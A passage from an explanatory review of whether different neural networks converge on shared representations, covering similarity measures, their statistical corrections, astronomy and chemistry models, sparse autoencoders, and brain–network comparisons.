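| Goldfish | tiger, cat | cat, dog | 1 |

The models agree on 7 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7. Even unrelated models would score 0.5 on average, because each list contains two of the four other animals. With n items and k neighbours per list, the chance level is k/(n − 1).

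### The original measurements

The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that networks become more alike as they improve. Huh and colleagues tested this in two comparisons, both using ten nearest neighbours.

One study compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and tested each model on 19 other visual tasks. A model counted as solving a task if it did at least 80% as well as the best of the 78. Models that solved many tasks were similar to each other, while weak models varied more. But the models also differed in architecture and training data. Seventeen were vision transformers and 61 were networks of an older design, some of which had learned only from synthetic images. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of competence from the effects of architecture and data.

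The other comparison used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Huh and colleagues took language models from three families and five kinds of vision model, compared every layer of each language model with every layer of each vision model, and kept the highest score for each pair. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. More detailed captions also made the match closer.

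The highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that two models shared on average about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models. Some of the agreement also came from a common source, text. CLIP, a vision model that learns from captioned pictures, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, and agreed less after further training to classify images.

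The choice of data also matters. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros objected that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what people see is hard to put into words. Efros has advised three of the hypothesis's four authors. Phillip Isola, the senior author, thinks looking for what models have in common explains more than studying their differences.

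### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

One cause is *width*, the number of neurons in a layer. In a very wide layer of random noise, all inputs are almost equally far apart, so two unrelated layers produce nearly the same table of distances. For Gaussian noise with n inputs and d neurons per layer, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. Activity in real networks is less random, so the inflation is smaller, but Gröger and colleagues found it there as well. Mutual nearest neighbours largely avoids the problem because its chance level depends only on k and n.

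The other cause is depth. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 80-layer models have 6,400. If researchers report only the best pair, deeper models have more chances to score well by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They randomly reassigned the captions to the pictures, repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and noted the score. After many shuffles, they took the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded as the threshold τ. The corrected score is

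(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large one scores 0.84 with a threshold of 0.80. Both have a corrected score of 0.2, so the large model's apparent advantage came entirely from its size.

They then repeated the Wikipedia comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. This table shows how closely each measure of similarity followed the language models' ability:

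| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Better models were more alike in which items they represented as close together, but not in the distances between those items, even over short ranges. Gröger and colleagues call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. A comparison of language models with video models gave similar results, although the representations in small video models had little in common with those in any language model.

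This weakens the original hypothesis less than it may seem to. Huh and colleagues had already found only a very weak trend with CKA, which is why they used nearest neighbours. They argued that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The correlations are also still around 0.4 after correction. Gröger and colleagues say that their hypothesis refines the Platonic one, since models that matched on all distances would also match on neighbours. They contacted Huh's team before publication, and Brbić told EPFL that the response was "very constructive".

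A claim that models share one representation is much stronger if it doesn't depend on a single measure of similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between performance and similarity is limited to nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that studies with different criteria have reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

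### From a thousand items to fifteen million

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev, Efros and colleagues, 2026) also questions the nearest-neighbour result, because 1,024 items is a very sparse sample of the world. If the collection contains only a few cars, any model that recognises cars will list the same ones as neighbours. With millions of items, the vision model may pick out cars in the same pose, while the language model picks out captions about the same make of car.

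They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the scores were:

| | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Single nearest neighbour | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so having more items does not fully explain the drop. Smaller tests with captioned video and sound showed a similar decline.

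The scores stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, so that it always contained the nearest 1% of items, or 10,000 neighbours in a collection of a million. With that many items, the trend with language ability vanished when they used the ten nearest neighbours and returned when they used the nearest 1%.

The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, which is also about 1%, so it mostly measured whether models agree about broad categories. The same applies to what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement, since they used the same numbers. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models represent the world similarly at a coarse level but differ in the details.

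Short captions could explain part of this, since a language model can't group cars by pose if the captions don't mention it. Koepke and colleagues therefore had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of labelled photographs. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. Measured by the rank correlation between the two models' distances, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models, compared with 83–92% when measured by CKA, which depends mostly on the few directions in which the items vary most.

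The division between coarse and fine isn't completely sharp, though. The rank correlation was 77–85% of the level for two vision models within single categories, and about 84% between the averages of whole categories. The large collections are better evidence that the models differ in details.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the 2024 study. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than the newer models' average did, so agreement seemed to have levelled off. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. The study used only one family of vision models, so language models might still agree more with better vision models.

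Some of the disagreement comes from how similarity is measured. When Koepke and colleagues gave each picture several captions, or each caption several pictures, the scores fell, because a picture's nearest neighbour could be another picture with the same caption. They consider this a flaw in the method, not evidence against convergence.

Among 15 million items, a score of 0.008 is far above chance. The results are compatible with the environment constraining broad categories, such as cars and dogs, and constraining finer distinctions much less. But they don't show that the categories come from the environment. Koepke and colleagues point out that one would expect agreement at this level anyway, because the models' internet data overlap.

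### Similar representations, different answers

Models that arrange questions the same way might still answer them differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) examined this in 16 language models from eight families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

Usama and Chang found that models represent hard problems more similarly than easy ones. In the main group of 14 models, the average CKA was 0.897 for problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 for problems that at least ten solved. One would expect the opposite if representations converge because models get reality right. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have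 to work alike. This explanation fits Huh and colleagues' idea that demanding tasks leave fewer workable representations, but Usama and Chang proposed it only after seeing the result.

They also split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it, so the models encoded the questions similarly but diverged as they produced answers.

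The CKA scores are hard to interpret, because untrained models scored 0.864 while trained ones scored 0.612. Training can't have produced the similarity between untrained models, so it must come from the architecture or from the measure. The measure is a likely source, because the hard and easy groups contained only about 200 problems each, while layers in models of this size have thousands of neurons, so the bias from width should be large. The five problems that every model solved scored 0.912, as one would expect from such a small sample.

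The nearest-neighbour scores, which are more trustworthy, also showed modestly more agreement on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584). The drop in the later layers may arise simply because those layers prepare an output in each model's own vocabulary of word fragments, and these vocabularies differ.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's internal activity whether that model would answer correctly. On other models, the classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed this information from a model, only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers changed. But since the classifier was only slightly better than guessing, there was little shared information to remove. The experiment shows that similar representations needn't lead to similar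 answers, but it doesn't directly compare how the models reason.

### Galaxies

In all these comparisons, people chose what to photograph and what to write about it. Telescope data are a better test because galaxies formed independently of human categories, and different instruments record different light from the same galaxy.

In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared 11 families of models on images from three sources, including the James Webb Space Telescope, and on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. They also tested how well a linear formula could recover three properties of a galaxy from each model's representation of it: its redshift (how much its light has stretched on the way to Earth), the mass of its stars, and how fast it forms new stars relative to that mass.

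Larger models generally represented these properties better. The better models also gave each galaxy more similar sets of neighbours, even when one model used images and the other used spectra. CKA showed no such trend. Borrell and colleagues applied Gröger and colleagues' correction to both measures, so these results support the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis. Each neighbourhood also covered a much smaller share of the data than in the Wikipedia test. It contained ten of the 18,600 galaxies with both images and spectra, or about 0.05%.

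Captions and human labels can't explain how a spectrum model arranges galaxies. But only two of the 11 families had trained mainly on astronomical data, one on images and one on spectra. The others had learned from ordinary pictures or video, in some cases with text. Two of these models might arrange galaxies alike because both learned about brightness, colour and texture from similar photographs. The comparison with the spectrum model is the strongest evidence because that model had never seen an ordinary picture.

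Models can be similar because they learned from a common source. The DINOv3 models, for example, learn by imitating a larger "teacher" model. The bigger DINOv3 models were more like their teacher but less like the average model from other families.

Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the same researchers, tested how informative this kind of agreement is in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*. For each of 36 models, they compared its responses to images of the same galaxies from two surveys, or compared its response to the images with another model's response to the spectra. In all 139 comparisons, at least one layer showed more agreement about neighbours than expected by chance, even after correcting for the search over layers. But larger models didn't agree more, contrary to what the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

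They then fitted a linear formula to predict redshift from a model's representation of one survey, and applied it unchanged to the same model's representation of the other. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The mean score was 0.50 within the same survey. Across surveys, every model scored below zero, with a median of −1.43.

The models could still have encoded redshift in both surveys. A formula for predicting ice-cream sales from the temperature in Celsius would fail badly on temperatures in Fahrenheit, although hot days are next to hot days on both scales. Using infrared images might likewise shift all of a model's representations without changing which ones are neighbours. Refitting the formula, or first learning a translation between the surveys, could correct for that shift. Duraphe and colleagues deliberately ruled out both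 because they wanted to test whether the models already encoded physical properties in the same way for both surveys, and they found that the models didn't.

It also isn't clear what the agreement between models depends on. When Duraphe and colleagues statistically removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, most of the agreement about neighbours remained. The remaining agreement may depend on shape, on a property astronomers have no name for, or on something about the images that has little to do with physics.

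In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) combined the representations of 22 models into one without training the models further. The combination beat every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxies' physical properties and shapes, and it did better when the models had more varied architectures. This suggests that the models aren't interchangeable, since combining them would have added nothing if they had all reached the same representation. Smith and Sourav interpret each model as a noisy view of a common structure, in which case combining models averages out the noise. The models could also have learned different true things about galaxies, and the improvement alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

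### Molecules, materials and proteins

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports similar convergence in how models represent molecules, materials and proteins. The representations aligned significantly even though the models differed in architecture, training task and input format. Models that performed better also had more similar representations. Duraphe and colleagues cite related findings for models that read chemical formulas as text and for models that predict the forces between atoms.

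These results are harder to explain by human language than those from Wikipedia. The molecule and material datasets consist mainly of structures and energies from quantum-mechanical calculations, and the protein data come from laboratory measurements. A model that predicts energies has to capture how atoms attract and repel each other, which doesn't depend on how people describe those forces. An environmental constraint is therefore a more plausible explanation here than for photographs and captions.

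But the models could still be similar because they share training data. Many scientific models learn from the same few public databases, and chemists chose the structures in them. The quantum-mechanical calculations also use approximations, so models trained on them could all learn the same errors. A stronger test would compare models trained on a database of calculated values with models trained on a separate database of measurements.

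The astronomical comparisons have a similar weakness. Borrell and colleagues converted all the telescope images to three-colour pictures and adjusted their brightness in the same way, to suit models trained on photographs. The two families of astronomical models are also linked, because one was trained on images from the DESI Legacy Survey and the other on DESI spectra, and astronomers used the Legacy Survey's images to choose which galaxies DESI would observe.

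Developers can also make models alike less directly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often aim for human-like performance and favour designs that run well on existing hardware. Most of the models in these studies are transformers, including the one trained on spectra, so it still shares much of its design with models trained on captions.

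## Which individual features recur, and whether people can read them

CKA and nearest-neighbour scores measure how similar two models' representations are, but they can't identify which features the models share. To find out, researchers have to split each representation into separate features, and how they split it affects what they find.

### Splitting similarities into dimensions

One method starts with a table of how similar a model makes each pair of images, and explains the table with a short list of *dimensions*. Each dimension gives every image a number, called a *loading*. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their loadings. Suppose a model makes an orange similar to both a banana and a football, but gives the banana and the football a similarity of zero. Two dimensions can explain this:

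| Image | "Food" | "Round" |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Football | 0 | 1 |

These loadings give the orange a similarity of 0.7 to both the banana and the football. Loadings of 1 and 0 for the orange, 0.7 and −0.7 for the banana, and 0.7 and 0.7 for the football would give the same result. But those dimensions are much harder to name, since the first applies to all three images and the second is negative for the banana and positive for the football.

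*Non-negative factorisation* rules them out by requiring every loading to be zero or more. If S is the table of similarities and W the table of loadings, the method minimises ‖S − WWᵀ‖² over non-negative W. In this example, only "food" and "round" remain. In the theory of grid cells, the same kind of constraint selected between lattices that were otherwise equally good.

### What 162 vision models have in common

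Mahner and colleagues applied this method to 162 vision models. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded each model's activity in the last layer before its output. They then described each model with 50 dimensions, for a total of 8,100.

To measure how widely a dimension recurs, they paired the dimensions of every two models one to one, using the pairing with the closest overall match. A match scores 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional and 0 if no photograph has a loading on both. They corrected each score by shuffling the photographs, much as Gröger and colleagues did with captions. A dimension's *universality score* is its average corrected score across the other 161 models.

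The scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. A score of 1 isn't realistic, because factorising the same model twice from different random starts typically gives a match of only 0.84. The most widely shared dimension reached 64% of that ceiling, and the average model's dimensions scored about 0.2. Because each score is an average, 0.5 could mean a moderate match in every model or a very close match in half of them.

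Mahner and colleagues chose 1,059 representative dimensions and showed people the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each. The raters decided whether the photographs shared a kind of object, a visual appearance, both or neither. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared. Among the most shared, 80% involved a kind of object, such as food or animals. The labels are somewhat rough, since a typical rater agreed with the majority about two-thirds of the time.

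A separate calculation, without raters, measured how much of the variation in a dimension's loadings was between kinds of object. If a dimension is about dogs, all 12 photographs of dogs should have similar loadings, but if it is about bright backgrounds, their loadings may differ widely. The proportion was 78% in the most shared tenth of the dimensions and about 29% in the least shared tenth. Random loadings would give about 8%.

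These results come from a late layer, where one would expect models to sort images by kind. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis in earlier layers and found more agreement between models, with an average score of 0.38 near the input. But raters judged only 3% of the dimensions there to be purely about a kind of object. More widely shared dimensions were easier for people to read at every depth. Agreement between models therefore seems to be closest on visual properties in early layers, and the features that still recur in the last layers mostly represent kinds of object.

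But the shared dimensions weren't more important to the models. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the others explained the model's similarities between photographs. The loss was almost uncorrelated with the dimension's universality (0.01). Two models can therefore share a readable "animal" dimension and still arrange photographs quite differently, because each also relies on dimensions that the other lacks and that people can't name.

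### Looking for a cause

Mahner and colleagues then looked for properties of a model that would explain how universal its dimensions were. They averaged the scores of each model's 50 dimensions and compared models that differed mainly in one respect:

| What differed | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 trained to classify the same images | No significant effect |
| Size of the labelled training set | 12, in two matched groups | No effect |
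| Collection of captioned pictures | 7 with the same design | Scores more alike than for 7 random models |
| Number of parameters | 162 | Correlation 0.08 |
| Accuracy at classifying images | 101 | Rank correlation −0.04 |
| Visual task | 23 with the same design and images | Clear effect |

They conclude that none of these factors alone accounts for universality. The accuracy result fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that better models have more in common.

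The other results are weaker evidence against learning constraints than they may seem. Some of the groups were small, and the data for architecture are compatible with anything from no effect to a fairly large one. The visual task did matter, as networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from pictures. All of these single-task networks scored low, between about 0.05 and 0.12 for each group of tasks, which fits Huh and colleagues' argument that a narrow task leaves more freedom in how to represent the world.

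Another comparison used four models with the same design. The one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while the two trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. The face training set was more than twice as large as one of the object sets, so a shortage of pictures can't explain the face model's low score.

If the shared dimensions reflect the visual world, as Mahner and colleagues suggest, they should also resemble biological vision. Two macaques saw the same photographs, and models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in their inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing (r = 0.74). These models also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (r = 0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of people's choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% by chance.

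This could mean that models and primates respond to the same regularities. But most of the models learned from labels or captions people wrote, or from pictures people selected. Nine models were trained further to match human judgements of similarity, which made the dimensions more universal in eight of them. Human influence can therefore produce some of the agreement between models.

### Sparse autoencoders

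Fifty dimensions are too few to describe a large language model, because it covers a huge range of subjects. They also can't separate features in *superposition*, where a network represents more features than it has neurons.

For example, two neurons can represent three features if the features point in directions 120° apart:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
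| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to features A, B and C, so it can't be labelled with just one of them. But if only one feature is present at a time, you can tell which one from the activities of both neurons. The dot product of these activities with A's direction is 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B or C is. Replacing negative values with zero gives a detector that outputs 1 for A and 0 for B or C.

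A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns such directions from another network's activity. Its *encoder* calculates how strongly each feature is present:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here x is the model's activity, W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The *decoder* then approximates x by adding up the features' directions, weighted by f. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most features inactive, either by penalizing feature activity or by keeping only the k strongest features. This applies Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, which they used on photographs, to a network's internal activity. The full set of directions, called the *dictionary*, may contain tens of thousands of features, of which perhaps 32 are active at once.

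Some of the resulting features are easy to recognise. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one in the model Gemma 2 2B that is much more active on Chinese text than on text in other languages. But the decoder never rebuilds the activity perfectly and, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out, studying the features can't reveal anything about the part it misses.

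### How much depends on the random start

A dictionary of features is a poor guide to what models share if training a second dictionary on the same model produces different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on one model, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

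Autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. Those trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their roughly 131,000 features. Even when nine autoencoders for Pythia were compared, about 35% of the features in each one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The result also depends on the type of autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training method was robust to the random start. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs when autoencoders used the absolute-value penalty from sparse coding than when they kept only the k strongest features. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

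Shared features were easier to explain on average, as in the vision models, but there were many exceptions. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An AI-written description of this feature scored 0.87 out of 1 for how well it identified the texts that activated it. Yet the feature's closest match in the other autoencoder pointed in an almost unrelated direction and responded to fragments of words. Someone who had trained only the first autoencoder could easily have taken "country names in citations" for one of the model's basic concepts.

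Features that don't recur may still reflect something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that unstable features have little individual effect on the model's predictions and mostly respond to rare details of wording. But groups of them often span the same *subspace*, or set of directions, in every run. One dictionary might describe a plane by its horizontal and vertical axes and another by its two diagonals, so no single feature would match even though both describe the same plane. Eisenstat's random walk example raised the same problem, since agents with the same information may divide it up differently.

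According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. This is compatible with the vision study's finding that unshared dimensions mattered as much as shared ones, because a stable feature is one that the same model yields repeatedly, and it could still be absent from every other model.

### Features shared between language models

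Comparing features across models is harder, because directions in one model's activity have no fixed relation to directions in another's. Researchers can check whether two features respond to the same texts, or fit a translation from one model's activity to the other's before comparing them. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) takes the second approach.

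If researchers train a separate dictionary for each model, the random values each dictionary starts from affect how well the dictionaries match. When two dictionaries for the same model share only 30% of their features, a 30% match between different models would be no evidence that the models differ. Starting from the same random values can also inflate a match. Paulo and Belrose discuss a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. They learned from Google DeepMind that all the autoencoders used had started from the same random seed, so some of the agreement probably came from the autoencoders instead of the models.

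One solution is to train a single dictionary for several models, as *SharedSAE* (2026) and *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) do. *One Adapter Pair per Model* uses adapters to translate the activity of four language models into a common format. One autoencoder then learns 32,768 features from all four, without any label showing which model each example came from. When two of the models were given the same text, about 24 of their 32 strongest features were the same (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6). Two random sets of 32 would almost never share a feature, though the true chance level is higher because some features are active more often than others.

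The overlap was just as large for a fifth model, OLMo, which the autoencoder had not been trained on. One feature responded to numbers such as "three" in all the models, and another to many words for nationalities.

The new model's results make it unlikely that the autoencoder had only learned patterns specific to the first four models. But OLMo also had its own adapter, so the experiment shows that adapters can translate the models' activity into the same features, not that each model already keeps those features separate. Similarly, Alice could calculate her latent from Bob's even if Bob never calculated hers. Language models also all learn from text that people wrote, so one would expect them to share a feature for nationalities.

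### Neurons that are already readable

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because many individual neurons seemed unreadable, like the one that responded to both cats and cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that fixable problems mostly caused this. In the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network that contains the cat-and-car neuron, almost no neurons were easy to read. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were.

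If this is right, how readable individual neurons are depends strongly on the learner, since the pictures didn't change. Two readable networks may still have different neurons. Better tools for examining neurons also helped change researchers' outlook, so part of the earlier confusion may have come from poor measurement.

Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against treating this as an increase from the earlier figure of 1.7% for readable neurons, because the two numbers measure different things.

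*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that networks can develop sparse activity without an explicit sparsity penalty, which would help explain why ordinary image classifiers learn the same edge detectors as sparse coding.

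### Do readable features only seem universal?

People notice features they can name, so they may report those more often and find them wherever they look. If researchers examined a thousand features in each of two networks and published only the ten they understood from each, both lists might include "dog" and "face" even if the networks otherwise had little in common.

The vision study largely avoids this problem, because its universality scores didn't depend on the raters. The raters also rejected most of the least shared dimensions, so they weren't finding patterns everywhere. To check the labels without raters, Mahner and colleagues tried to predict each dimension's loadings from a language model's representations of the object names, and from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Dimensions that were easier to predict in these ways tended to be more universal, with rank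 correlations of 0.62 and 0.68. The correlation was zero for predictions from simple image statistics, such as brightness and contrast.

They also tested whether the method would find shared dimensions in anything:

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Image pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
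| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

The first four rows show that what trained models share comes from training rather than from the method. In the last row, however, untrained networks agreed with each other slightly more than trained ones did. A network with random weights still preserves some differences between photographs, and similar architectures may preserve similar ones. Agreement is therefore evidence of learned concepts only alongside other evidence, such as the link to macaque brain activity, which was strong for trained models and absent for untrained ones (r = 0.06).

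The method might still favour readable dimensions in other ways. Non-negative loadings tend to be easier to interpret, although this constraint applied to every dimension, shared or not. If the factorisation recovers a dimension unreliably, that dimension could also look incoherent and fail to match other models, even when the model contains a clear feature. For some dimensions, repeated runs on one model had a match as low as 0.23, so unreliable recovery may explain part of the link between readability and recurrence.

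All of these controls still use materials that people made or chose. The photographs show objects with everyday names, sorted into categories that match those names. Mahner and colleagues got a similar ranking of models with a second set of photographs, taken in cluttered scenes from unusual angles, but these also showed everyday objects. WordNet and the language model are also human products. The controls therefore rule out the simplest version of the objection, that raters' impressions create the pattern, but they can't show that equally widespread features without human names are rare. To look for such features, one could repeat the analysis on images that nobody chose for their contents, such as random frames from cameras left in forests or on the seabed.

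Names can also make two features seem more similar than they are. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes researchers finding a feature that seemed to stand for God. They later saw that such features might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to seemingly unrelated text. Two models could therefore each have a "God" feature that responds to mostly different passages. Matching features by their activity on the same inputs, as the vision study did, avoids this mistake.

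It is also unclear how many features the existing methods miss. Without a complete list of even one large model's features, nobody can say what fraction of them are readable or what fraction other models share. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into readable components and explain how these produce behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, with more focus on research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within about 18 months.

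Some newer methods don't use a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. The descriptions became more informative with training, although the training rewarded only accurate reconstruction. However, this method is more biased than a dictionary as a way to find which features recur, because everything it recovers has to be expressed in human language, which favors what people can read.

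## Brains, species and networks compared

Researchers often show the same pictures or sentences to a brain and a network and measure how well the two match, as Mahner and colleagues did with macaque recordings. These studies provide some of the best-known evidence for convergence, but the results depend on how researchers score a match.

### Scoring a network against a brain

Most studies of people use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow in small cubes of tissue called *voxels*. Each voxel contains many thousands of neurons, so it does not naturally correspond to any one unit in a network.

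One common method fits a *linear map*. For each voxel, researchers find the weighted sum of the network's activities that best reproduces the voxel's responses to some of the pictures. They then use that sum to predict the voxel's responses to the remaining pictures, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses. Another method, *representational similarity analysis*, needs no fitting. Like the comparisons of pretrained models, it measures how far apart the responses to each pair of pictures are. It then correlates the brain's distances with the network's.

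Linear mapping and similarity analysis can give opposite results. Suppose a network encodes colour strongly and the number of objects faintly, while a brain region does the reverse. A linear map can amplify the network's faint number signal, so the network scores well. In the similarity analysis, the network's distances depend mostly on colour and the brain's mostly on number, so the network scores badly.

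Brain recordings are also noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't score 1. Researchers estimate the best attainable score, the *noise ceiling*, from how well repeated recordings agree. If two recordings of a voxel's responses to the same pictures have a correlation of 0.49, a model that perfectly predicted the voxel's true responses would have a correlation of √0.49 = 0.7 with either recording. A network that scores 0.56 has reached 80% of that ceiling.

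Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, reported that the most powerful language models predicted brain responses up to the noise ceiling. This means only that the models predicted what the recordings captured reliably, which may be a small part of what the brain does.

### What networks share with each other and with people

If convergence explains why networks resemble brains, the features a network shares with the brain should also be the ones it shares with other networks. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this. They split each layer's activity into principal components, or separate directions of variation, and tried to predict each component in two ways:

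- Its *universality* is the median correlation when they predicted it from each of the other networks in the set.
- Its *brain similarity* is the average correlation when they predicted it from the fMRI responses of each of eight people, using 872 photographs that all of them had seen.

Most components scored near zero on both measures, but a small minority scored high on both. Almost none were similar to the brain but peculiar to a few networks. This table shows how closely the two scores were related, before and after Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank, which reflects how much of the layer's variation it accounts for:

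| What differed between the networks | Networks | Components | Rank correlation | After controlling for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random start, with no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The control matters because components with a lot of variation tend to be universal anyway. It roughly halved the correlations, but they remained well above zero.

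Surprisingly, the untrained networks had the highest correlation, but even their most universal components were much less similar to the brain than those of trained networks. In a late layer of the networks trained on different tasks, similarities between photographs based on the 100 most universal components correlated at 0.37 with similarities based on captions. The correlation was 0.00 for the least universal components and 0.05 for the most universal components of untrained networks. The shared components that training produced therefore reflect things such as animals, food and people, while those of untrained networks mostly reflect broad patterns of light and dark.

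A post on LessWrong, also titled *universal dimensions of visual representation*, called this result among the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The result is good evidence that what these networks share with people doesn't depend on one architecture or task, but weaker evidence that it comes from the structure of the world, because the networks in each set had all learned from the same collection of photographs. In a preliminary test, Chen and Bonner compared four networks trained on different collections, such as faces or places, and again found a shared set of components that were the most similar to the brain, though people had taken and selected all these photographs too.

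Chen and Bonner also stress that universality depends on which networks one compares. If researchers trained a set of networks to count red pixels, the red-pixel count would be a universal feature within that set but have little to do with the brain.

Their most striking claim is that a network reduced to its five or ten most universal components matches the brain about as well as the whole network does. They measured the match with representational similarity analysis, which gives the most weight to the directions with the most variation. According to *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, people's brains share information across thousands of dimensions, and standard methods detect only the most prominent. Ten components may therefore score well but still be too few to describe what people see.

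Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, studied language as well as vision. They compared sentences and images that high-performing models represented similarly with others on which the models disagreed. The models matched human brain responses better when they agreed with each other. Part of this result is unavoidable, because models that disagree with each other can't all agree with the brain. But models that agree could all have differed from the brain in the same way, and the better match suggests they mostly didn't.

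### Neurons tuned to number

People and monkeys are close relatives, so they may see alike because of their shared ancestry. Crows are a better test because their last common ancestor with monkeys lived about 320 million years ago, before mammals evolved the six-layered neocortex that handles much of their most complex processing. Birds lack this layered structure and use other regions for this processing, including the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL).

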